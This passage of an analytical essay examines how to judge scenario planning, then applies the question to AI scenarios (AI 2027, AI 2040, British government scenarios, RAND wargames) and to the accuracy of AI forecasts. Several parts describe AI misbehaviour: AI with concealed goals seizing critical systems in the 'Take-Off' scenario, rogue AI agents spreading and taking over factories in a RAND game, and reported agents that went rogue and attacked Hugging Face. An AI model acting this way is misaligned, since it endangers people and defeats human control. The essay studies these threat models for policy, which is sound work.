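This is awkward for Wack's method, which destroys managers' old view and relies on them to build a new one. These managers faced several frightening futures and, apparently, no course of action they could bear to consider, so they kept their old view. To avoid the same result, a planner could work out at least one tolerable response before presenting the threats.

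The strategy scholar Richard Whittington reinterpreted the case in 2006, focusing less on the managers' psychology than on the practical craft of strategy work, including the facilitators' skill and how people used the tools. Hodgkinson and Wright replied that he had misread their case.

If Whittington is right, a more skillful facilitator might have succeeded with the same managers and scenarios, but if the trouble was stress, skill might not have been enough. One case can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can rerun the workshop with a different facilitator. Any explanation that rests on the managers' defenses also has the drawback that every consultant can use it when a client ignores the advice.

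### An aim that cannot fail

Scenario planning can be judged in a way that lets no outcome count against it. Suppose a planner writes a scenario in which the oil price collapses. If it does, people will call her farsighted. If it doesn't, she can say the scenario opened the managers' minds. If the managers ignored it, she can say they were not ready.

People who write about scenarios use more than one of these standards. When a scenario turns out to be wrong, its defenders say that accuracy was never the aim. Yet Chermack says that planners had "great success" in anticipating the oil shocks of the 1970s, the September 11 attacks and the possible effects of Hurricane Katrina, because they had written stories quite similar to what happened. He acknowledges that officials handled some of these events better than others. But New Orleans still flooded, so he is counting a scenario as a success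 for being accurate, even if it changed very little. The introduction to Wack's first article similarly presents Shell as an exception among companies that rely on poor forecasts.

Each defense is sometimes correct. A scenario can expose a weakness in a company's finances even if the events in it never happen, and managers do sometimes ignore good advice. Preparing for a crisis that doesn't come may still have been sensible, like insuring a house that never burns down. The problem is choosing a defense only after seeing the result.

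Wack was stricter with himself than this. He admitted that his 1971 scenarios had failed and that most of Shell's critical decision centers had not acted on the 1972 ones, and he blamed the planners rather than the managers. Wilkinson and Kupers describe talks he gave before retiring, in which he mocked ordinary corporate planning as a "corporate rain dance", a phrase from the management theorist Russell Ackoff. The dance happens at the same time every year and doesn't affect the weather, but afterwards everyone finds a way to connect it with whatever weather they get.

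People have noticed when scenario work failed. Wack noticed because he was looking for changed decisions and didn't find them. Hodgkinson and Wright hoped for a particular change in one management team and saw the team do the opposite.

Academic research has not made failure much easier to see. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) describes how scholars habitually complain that scenario planning lacks theory and that its methods are in chaos, then make the problem worse by adding another theory or classification of methods. If the complaint is right, Spaniol and Rowland argue, the field needs much more evidence to choose between the theories and methods it already has. Otherwise, scholars should drop the complaint and treat the variety as a strength. Of these two options, only gathering more evidence would help a company find out which methods don't work.

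### A fair test

A randomized trial with many organizations would give the best answer, but a single company can do a useful test with little more than an hour of writing. For example, before seeing the scenario, each planner who wanted to expand Shell's refineries in 1981 could have written down what she believed about the market, which options she was considering and what she intended to recommend. She might have put the chance of Europe using more oil in 1985 than in 1980 at 80%.

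The scenario team then writes down the change it expects, for example that the average estimate will fall below 50% and that at least one refining planner will propose delaying the expansion. If the team thinks some planners are too set in their ways to listen, it names them now. Half of the refining planners, chosen at random, work with the scenario right away. The others spend the same amount of time discussing the market and see the scenario a year later.

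Suppose the planners who saw the scenario lower their estimate from 80% to 30%, while the others lower theirs from 80% to 50% just from reading about the recession in the newspapers. If Europe then uses less oil in 1985, the Brier scores are 0.64 for an estimate of 80%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.09 for 30%. Lower scores are better, so the scenario group has improved by 0.55. But the other group improved by 0.39, so the scenario accounts for only 0.16 of the improvement.

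If Europe uses more oil instead, the scenario group scores 0.49 and the others 0.25. The scenario would then have made its readers' forecasts less accurate, even though it changed their minds as the team expected. The result on a single question could be luck, so the planners should answer twenty or more.

Checking both whether managers changed their view and which view fitted events better gives four possible results.

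| | The new view fitted events better | The old view fitted events better |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers adopted the new view** | The scenario helped | The scenario did harm |
| **Managers kept the old view** | They missed a good warning | They were right to resist |

If changed minds are the only measure of success, a scenario that persuades people to make a bad decision, such as Shell's investment in nuclear reactors, counts as much as the 1973 oil scenarios, which helped the managers who acted on them before the embargo. The same measure also treats all unpersuaded people alike. Jefferson's colleagues missed a good warning about Iran, while anyone at Shell who refused to believe in a New Belle Epoque was right to resist.

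Van der Heijden would have objected to the probabilities, since he thought such numbers meaningless for unique events. The test would work without most of them. The refining planners could say whether they expect Europe to use more oil or less, and the company could look at which proposals they withdrew. The result would be cruder, because a planner who is almost certain would count the same as one who is only leaning one way.

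A more serious objection is that nobody can name an insight before having it. Wack could still have written down what he wanted managers to see, because he already knew it in 1972. But in van der Heijden's workshops the facilitator starts without an answer, and the group may discover something nobody expected. The team can then predict only the kind of change, for instance that managers will have more workable options and that at least one option will reach the board within a year. Outside judges can compare the managers' lists of options from before and after the workshop without knowing which is which, and the managers can answer questions about the market again two years later. Van der Heijden's old consultancy unit did part of this by going back to its clients after two or three years. It would only have had to ask them, on the first visit, what they expected to do differently.

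## What AI scenarios are meant to do, and what they have changed

People who write AI scenarios usually state their aim on the first page, which makes it easier to check whether they achieved it. Some offer a best guess, while others recommend a path, test government policies or rehearse a crisis. Wack would have asked whose view of the world each writer wanted to change, and van der Heijden would have asked whether those people had helped to write the scenario. Both would have asked whether anyone then made a different decision.

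### A best guess told as a story

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds ever more capable AI until superhuman systems arrive in 2027. The race to build them continues in one ending and slows down in the other. The team call the story their best guess and say that their goal is "predictive accuracy". Wack's team had stopped trying to write scenarios that would look good when compared with events, but Kokotajlo's team invite that comparison so that people can find out years later who was right.

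They also hoped to "spark a broad conversation" about where AI is heading, and planned to award prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The two aims can conflict. A story has to be readable to start a conversation, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material in a more engaging style. But the details that make a story engaging also make readers more prone to the conjunction error.

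The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw that draft away and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and that they added the more hopeful one later, starting from roughly the same premises. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (discussion games in which players respond to invented events) and comments from more than 100 people. This method makes writers ask what would follow from each step, but it still produces only one path out of many, as the team acknowledges.

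The title caused confusion, so in November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying they did not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. When they published the story, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which each forecaster thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

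In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving before 2027, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 46% spread thinly over later years. Her most likely single year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 77% chance that AGI will arrive later than that, and her cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030. A scenario set in her most likely year would therefore show AGI arriving sooner than she mostly expects. A minister who read only the scenario's title could easily miss this, and might also dismiss the whole danger if 2027 passed without AGI.

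Readers can already check some of the predictions. In the story, AI agents in 2025 make substantial code changes on their own but are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. The general direction was right. According to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI had developed from passive chatbots into increasingly autonomous agents. The longest software tasks it could complete about half the time grew from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But many people following AI in April 2025 expected better agents, so the team deserves only modest credit.

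AI 2027's more specific claims are a better test. In the story, the company OpenBrain is preparing to train a system with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as the story assumes for GPT-4, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. The most important prediction, superhuman AI in 2027, can't be checked yet, and its outcome alone can't show how good the team's forecasts were.

The team's forecasting records are also relevant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote a similar scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He and his colleagues say he got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and AI systems that reason in written steps. The team chose these successes itself. Eli Lifland's record is harder to dispute because he ranks first on the all-time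 leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program, though such programs mostly score short-range questions.

The story was written for almost anybody, but most of the people who helped with it were already interested in AI. Dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on the technology commented on it. Van der Heijden might have said that the people who helped learned more from the story than its readers did. The team says similarly that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed.

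### A plan and the story of its success

Four of the five people behind *AI 2027* later wrote *AI 2040* for a different purpose. The team, at AI Futures Project, calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way), and they delay its arrival until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

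The team predicts what would happen if governments carried out the plan, though it does not expect them to. Nobody will be able to check most of these predictions unless something like the deal takes place.

The team tells a story to test the plan, a method they call "scenario scrutiny". They think most AI policy proposals fail this test. When someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how a proposal would succeed, either they can't get from one step to the next or unpleasant side effects appear. The method resembles Wack's use of the three-miracles scenario.

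Unlike Wack's team, which was testing a view it wanted to discredit, these writers are testing their own proposal. They acknowledge that people have little to gain from looking for faults in policies they favor. Publishing a detailed plan gives critics something specific to attack, but a detailed success story can also make readers overestimate the plan's chance of working.

The team thinks AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, but in the story governments reach their deal in 2029. If the technology arrives near the start of that range, the deal comes too late. Van der Heijden would have tested Plan A in that future too, and in one where China refuses to sign. The team does compare Plan A with four other plans, but these vary what the United States does rather than the conditions it faces.

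The plan must change the minds of the leaders of two governments and several companies. The team talked to policymakers, national security specialists and experts at the main American AI companies. Those conversations may have made the plan more practical, but taking part in them did not mean agreeing to the plan, and the deal would also need support in Beijing.

### Five futures without odds

British officials had the more modest aim of letting policy teams in every department test their plans against the same set of futures. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios in June 2026, working with the country's AI Security Institute and its technology ministry.

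| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organizations give AI much freedom, and job losses are limited |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Freely available models nearly match the best private ones, and criminals use them widely |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, and people stay involved in most work |
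| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems |

The method came from an earlier set of scenarios, which the office developed in 2023. The office picked five uncertainties, such as how fast AI would improve and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part. For the 2026 set, the office split one uncertainty in two and rewrote the scenarios.

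The office says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is "outside the scope". It also argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by calculating probabilities, which is close to van der Heijden's position. But it had already judged likelihood when it discarded 19 combinations. It also makes other forecasts openly, for example that AI will keep improving and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced systems. Even in Slow Burn, the most cautious scenario, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030.

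The office also says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. This makes them flexible but hard to score. Nobody could say in 2030 which one had come true, and a forecaster's probabilities for them would not need to add up to 1.

Timing is a more practical problem. In the British set, AI surpasses experts across the board only in the Take-Off scenario, and only from 2029. *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. A department that tests a five-year training program against the British scenarios will therefore not find out how the program would fare if such systems arrived two years earlier. It may have good reasons for ignoring that possibility, but someone should state them.

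In other respects the office follows van der Heijden's advice. It hopes the scenarios will become a shared baseline for discussion across government, and asks each policy team to work out what they would mean in its own field. Civil servants who do this build part of the scenario themselves. But if every department uses the same five scenarios, they may all overlook the same possibility outside them.

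### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND uses scenarios in games. By late 2025 its researchers had run 52 sessions with nine invented AI crises. Girven, one of those researchers, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) brings together 26 of these games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, about AI causing severe economic disruption. The players, who came from government, business and civil society, warned in nearly every game that AGI could replace whole categories of workers very fast and that existing safety nets might be inadequate. The overall conclusion was that the disruption could outpace every tool the American government now has.

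Another game in the series is about a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of the game, which began in the spring of 2025. Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who do not prepare beforehand. They play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor.

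In the first turn, an expert tells the players that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have struck other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players ask questions and discuss what the president should do.

In all four sessions, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to stop China from making further moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks and keep the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly do both, so the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

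The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first advice.

They concluded that the government would need a faster way to identify who was behind an attack, experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI system, and backup systems for critical infrastructure. It would also need a prewritten plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

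The game's design produced some of these conclusions. The first turn hides the attacker's identity, so players naturally wanted a better way to discover it. The economic games likewise began with AI disrupting the economy. Players' comments can show which problems such a disruption might bring, but they aren't independent evidence that it will happen.

The games reach some of the people whose thinking RAND wants to influence. Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Everyone in the last session had worked in government. But RAND's researchers had written the scenario beforehand, and two hours is very short by van der Heijden's standards.

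The facilitator's final question comes closest to checking whether anyone changed their mind. But it compares the players' advice before and after the story changed, and any sensible person would change their advice on learning that the attacker was a machine. To find out whether the game changed how officials see the real world, RAND would have to ask them about real policies the week before the game and again some months later.

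### Attention, use and changed plans

A scenario can attract a lot of attention without changing anyone's plans. In February 2026, CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* described an economic slump caused by AI, in the form of a memo from June 2028. It opens by saying that it is "a scenario, not a prediction" and is meant to leave readers better prepared. Euronews (2026) then summarized the scenario's falling wages and approaching mortgage crisis, and wrote of what "the scenario predicts". The coverage shows that people noticed the story, but also that a retelling may call a scenario a prediction even when the original opens by saying it isn't one.

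*AI 2027* got the attention of Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most prominent AI researchers. Its introduction quotes his recommendation, which says such writing can help people notice important questions, but he doesn't mention doing anything differently because of it. The introduction names no government or company that changed its plans. *AI 2040* expresses a hope that something like its plan will still be carried out, so it doesn't claim that anyone has adopted it.

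Britain's Government Office for Science says that departments have tested policies against its earlier scenarios and regularly ask for them. It gives no example of a policy that failed such a test or that a department changed as a result, so its account is evidence that departments use the scenarios but doesn't show that the tests changed any policy.

The American games have produced a lot of advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games about an AI-designed virus, in which the 119 players' top priority was better systems for detecting outbreaks. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses five games, interviews and published research to advise businesses and charities on managing AI risks. Such advice changes a plan only when, say, a health agency pays for surveillance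 it would otherwise have turned down. The method Smith and colleagues describe ends with a report on what the players wanted. It doesn't include going back to the players later, which van der Heijden's consultancy unit did with its clients.

Others who run such games rely on their own impressions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked back on four years and 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures. They describe cases where they believe it showed players how complicated AI policy is. Facilitators with that much experience probably notice a lot, but they also want their game to work, which may bias their impressions.

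Officials should be more likely to use the results of an exercise they helped run. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes a workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. Wack would still have judged the workshop by what the office did afterward.

The clearest sign of a practical change comes from a less dramatic exercise. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that in June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and security firms held their first rehearsal of a cyberattack involving an important AI system. Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together for first AI attack* reports that it helped the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, work out whom to contact in private companies during an incident. This is a small improvement, but it doesn't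 depend on the exercise having changed anyone's mind. CISA also planned to use the lessons in a guide to AI incidents.

### When the rehearsal becomes the news

On October 9, 2026, Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relayed an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also practicing for the backlash after an AI disaster. They thought the disaster would most likely be a cyberattack on services such as banking or the internet. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026), published the same day, likened the exercises to the Pentagon's war games.

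In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), who writes about cybersecurity policy, argues that the companies were following a thirty-year-old script. In that script, catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless the story frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, and readers conclude that if such serious people are worried, there must be something to worry about.

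The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. Lawson notes that President Reagan saw it before it aired and wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views. If so, the film had the effect on Reagan that Wack wanted scenarios to have on managers, although it gave him no information about how likely a nuclear war was.

RAND later borrowed the name for its exercises, and its AI games use the same format. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise that RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995, about a conflict with Iran around 2000 that involved attacks on computer systems. Lawson observes that the United States was at war with Iran when he wrote, and that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. One war a quarter of a century later is a weak test of the scenario, but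 it is a reminder that people can rehearse a danger many times without learning how large it is.

Lawson is right that a rehearsal is poor evidence of danger, because large companies rehearse all kinds of crises. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a disastrous AI cyberattack is close. She believes there is a 90% chance the companies would hold these exercises if it were close, and an 80% chance if it were not. Learning of the exercises should raise her estimate only to about 11%. If the companies also gain when lawmakers are frightened, the two probabilities are closer still, and her estimate should rise even less.

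But there is better evidence of danger than the rehearsals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went rogue and targeted Hugging Face, another AI company. The following month more than 100 companies signed a letter calling for urgent work on cyber defense. The letter has some of the weaknesses Lawson describes, because the signatories include companies with something to sell, but the incident avoids them because it is something AI agents actually did. It doesn't show that they could cut off a city's water, and a scenario in which attacks escalate that far has to justify each step.

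*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), written for business leaders, begins with the Hugging Face incident and other recent events before moving to the future. Wack also started with facts that people could check. This lets readers see which parts of a scenario have already happened and which the writer has imagined.

### Preparing for a crisis without a date

People who run these exercises have a good answer to part of Lawson's criticism. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that national security leaders rarely choose what they deal with. The attacks of September 11, 2001, overturned President George W. Bush's plans to reduce American commitments abroad, and revolts in the Arab world drew President Obama back to a region he was trying to leave. Preparation for either crisis could be useful without a prediction of its date. Smith and colleagues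 similarly expect the United States to make much of its AI policy in response to particular crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to legislate for in advance.

Lawson accepts that planning matters and quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. *AI 2040* quotes a version of the same remark in support of its own scenario. So the disagreement is less about whether to work through scenarios than about what people do with them afterwards.

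When a company's managers practice for a crisis they would have to handle, the exercise is supposed to change their own thinking. They can use what they learn to decide who may shut a system down, or whom to call in the middle of the night. Lawson's criticism applies much more strongly when the same story goes to Congress. According to the Axios report he quotes, the companies' preparations included "racing to educate members of Congress". The lawmakers did not take part in the exercise, cannot easily check its assumptions, and are hearing about it from companies whose business their laws would affect.

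Lawson says the companies expected a disaster of this kind within 6 to 12 months. A team can practice its response without believing that forecast, so the case for rehearsal doesn't support it. Anyone can check the forecast in October 2027. If the companies want Congress to act on it, they should say how likely they think the disaster is and what would count as one, so that lawmakers can judge the warning now and score it later.

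## How good probabilities about AI have been

Lawmakers can ask an AI company how likely a disaster is, but the answer will help only if people can estimate such probabilities well. Forecasters now have a track record on AI questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as how high a system will score on a test. They have no comparable record on AI catastrophe, although the same people often give probabilities for both.

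### Months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about the greatest dangers could persuade one another. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and its 172 questions ranged from test scores a few years ahead to whether humanity would survive the century. Participants explained their reasoning to one another and could earn money by changing others' forecasts.

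In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The critics Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind, though they distrust its numbers.

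Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The organizers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

The organizers also needed a way to reward accurate forecasts about human extinction, even though nobody would be left to collect a prize if it happened. They paid participants to predict one another's long-range forecasts. This encourages good forecasts if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth, but if everyone shares a mistake, a participant does best by predicting that mistake.

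### Four surprises

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four results in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
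| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results alone favors the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favor it by about 65 to 1. But a general improvement in AI would raise all four, so together they may be little stronger evidence than one result.

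The experts may not have understood their field better, either. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people expect fast progress in the technology they work on, and AI happened to advance quickly.

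The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned figures that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

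Accuracy on the 38 near-term questions did not show whose views on extinction to trust, though the organizers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, so the participants most worried about extinction had forecast the near future about as well as the least worried.

### Almost as good as the professionals

Software can now answer short-range forecasting questions nearly as well as skilled people. Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20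 points.

Some of the bots' performance comes from combining them into a team, since four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion, although the institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusted earlier claims of parity because researchers had tested AI systems on events that were already over, and information about the outcomes can leak into such tests. Metaculus's contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

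A planner who wants to watch fifty dated signs can therefore get decent probabilities for them cheaply. These contests don't show that a bot can judge the risk of extinction. A bot learns from what people have written, so on that question it may largely repeat their opinions.

### Forecasting a measure that keeps changing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, or 80% in a stricter version. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

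Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so AI had nearly reached both forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

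Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, had a similar experience. In January, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, she predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range from 15 to 40. A model released in February had a horizon of about 12 hours, though METR's 95% interval ran from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

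In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below the guess that replaced it. But AI could do nearly all of METR's old tasks by then, and the new figure comes from a harder set, so her later guess may have been right for the old kind of task. Her forecast had a number and a date, but it is hard to score because METR had to replace the measure before the year ended.

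The change in pace matters more than either forecast. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows three to four times in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. A forecaster relying on the older trend could be wrong by a factor of about three within a year.

### What AI can do, where people use it and what it changes

Forecasts about AI also mislead when people confuse three different events. In an April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an AI system first has an ability, when people use it widely, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first, and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

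The gaps between these events can be long. American factories began using electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but gaining users doesn't necessarily change how companies work. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

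Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of this 69-year gap is reasonable because employers need time to adopt a technology, but adoption seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel shows why a single date for AGI can mislead without the probability attached to it. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks. The system also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the people it replaced. The institute asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they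 would, and 2050 as the middle date if they did. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a middle date of 2047.

Metaculus's forecasters put AGI at about 2033, using an easier definition. The two groups answered different questions, so a minister who saw both dates might wrongly think they disagreed by 17 years. Neither date is a forecast of when AI becomes dangerous. A system could be dangerous inside the company that built it before it can do every office job, and long before anyone sells it at an acceptable price.

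### A guess with a decimal point

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They see three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic, including counting similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among a city's drivers, and calculating from a reliable theory. Scientists do both for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and they use physics to calculate how large an impact would ruin farming worldwide. Forecasters of extinction risk from AI have no similar events to count and no such theory.

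The only reason the forecaster can then give the skeptic to trust her is her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from a record of ordinary forecasts whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores that the first was better.

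The figure of a trillion exaggerates the difficulty, because it is based on the two forecasters answering different questions, nearly all of them about ordinary events. A list of only rare disasters would expose the mistake much sooner. If someone gave each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and her estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. But nobody can write a list of 300 disasters that resemble AI extinction, and a person who judges floods well may not judge AI well, so the conclusion still holds even though the figure is too high.

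Their other argument is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch is not one. Their objection does not extend to forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a track record on those. They recommend addressing extinction risk with policies that help even if the risk is negligible and remain sensible across a range of estimates. Van der Heijden chose strategies in much the same way.

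The best reply is that governments, like scenario planners, rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. If a government lets AI development continue because it thinks the danger is too unlikely, it is relying on an unstated estimate that nobody else can challenge.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such estimates too when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under the essay that they can't be confident of this if the risk is as uncertain as they say. Lina Khan, then head of the American Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic. Their own limit for optimism is therefore about 0.015%, which is far more informative than "negligible".

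Still, officials' need for an estimate doesn't mean that anyone has a good one. An official who hears "3%" may take it for a measurement. Officials would get a fairer idea of how little anyone knows if they heard how widely the experts' estimates ranged, and that most superforecasters' estimates were near the bottom of that range or below it. Narayanan and Kapoor added that they would trust the superforecasters if they had to choose one group. The tournament's later results weaken the case for that preference, since the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and did worse on AI.

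### When everyone makes the same mistake

Combining many forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person. In the tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. But combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the true figure is 30 and ten people guess between 10 and 20, their average will be too low, and adding more people with the same outlook won't correct it.

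The AI forecasts show signs of such an error. In 2022 both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI results. In 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecast for the time horizon, and both forecasts looked too low before the survey had closed. METR's long-run trend, starting from 1.5 hours in April, gives about 3.7 hours by the end of December, which is close to both medians. Many panelists may therefore have extended the same curve, in which case their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

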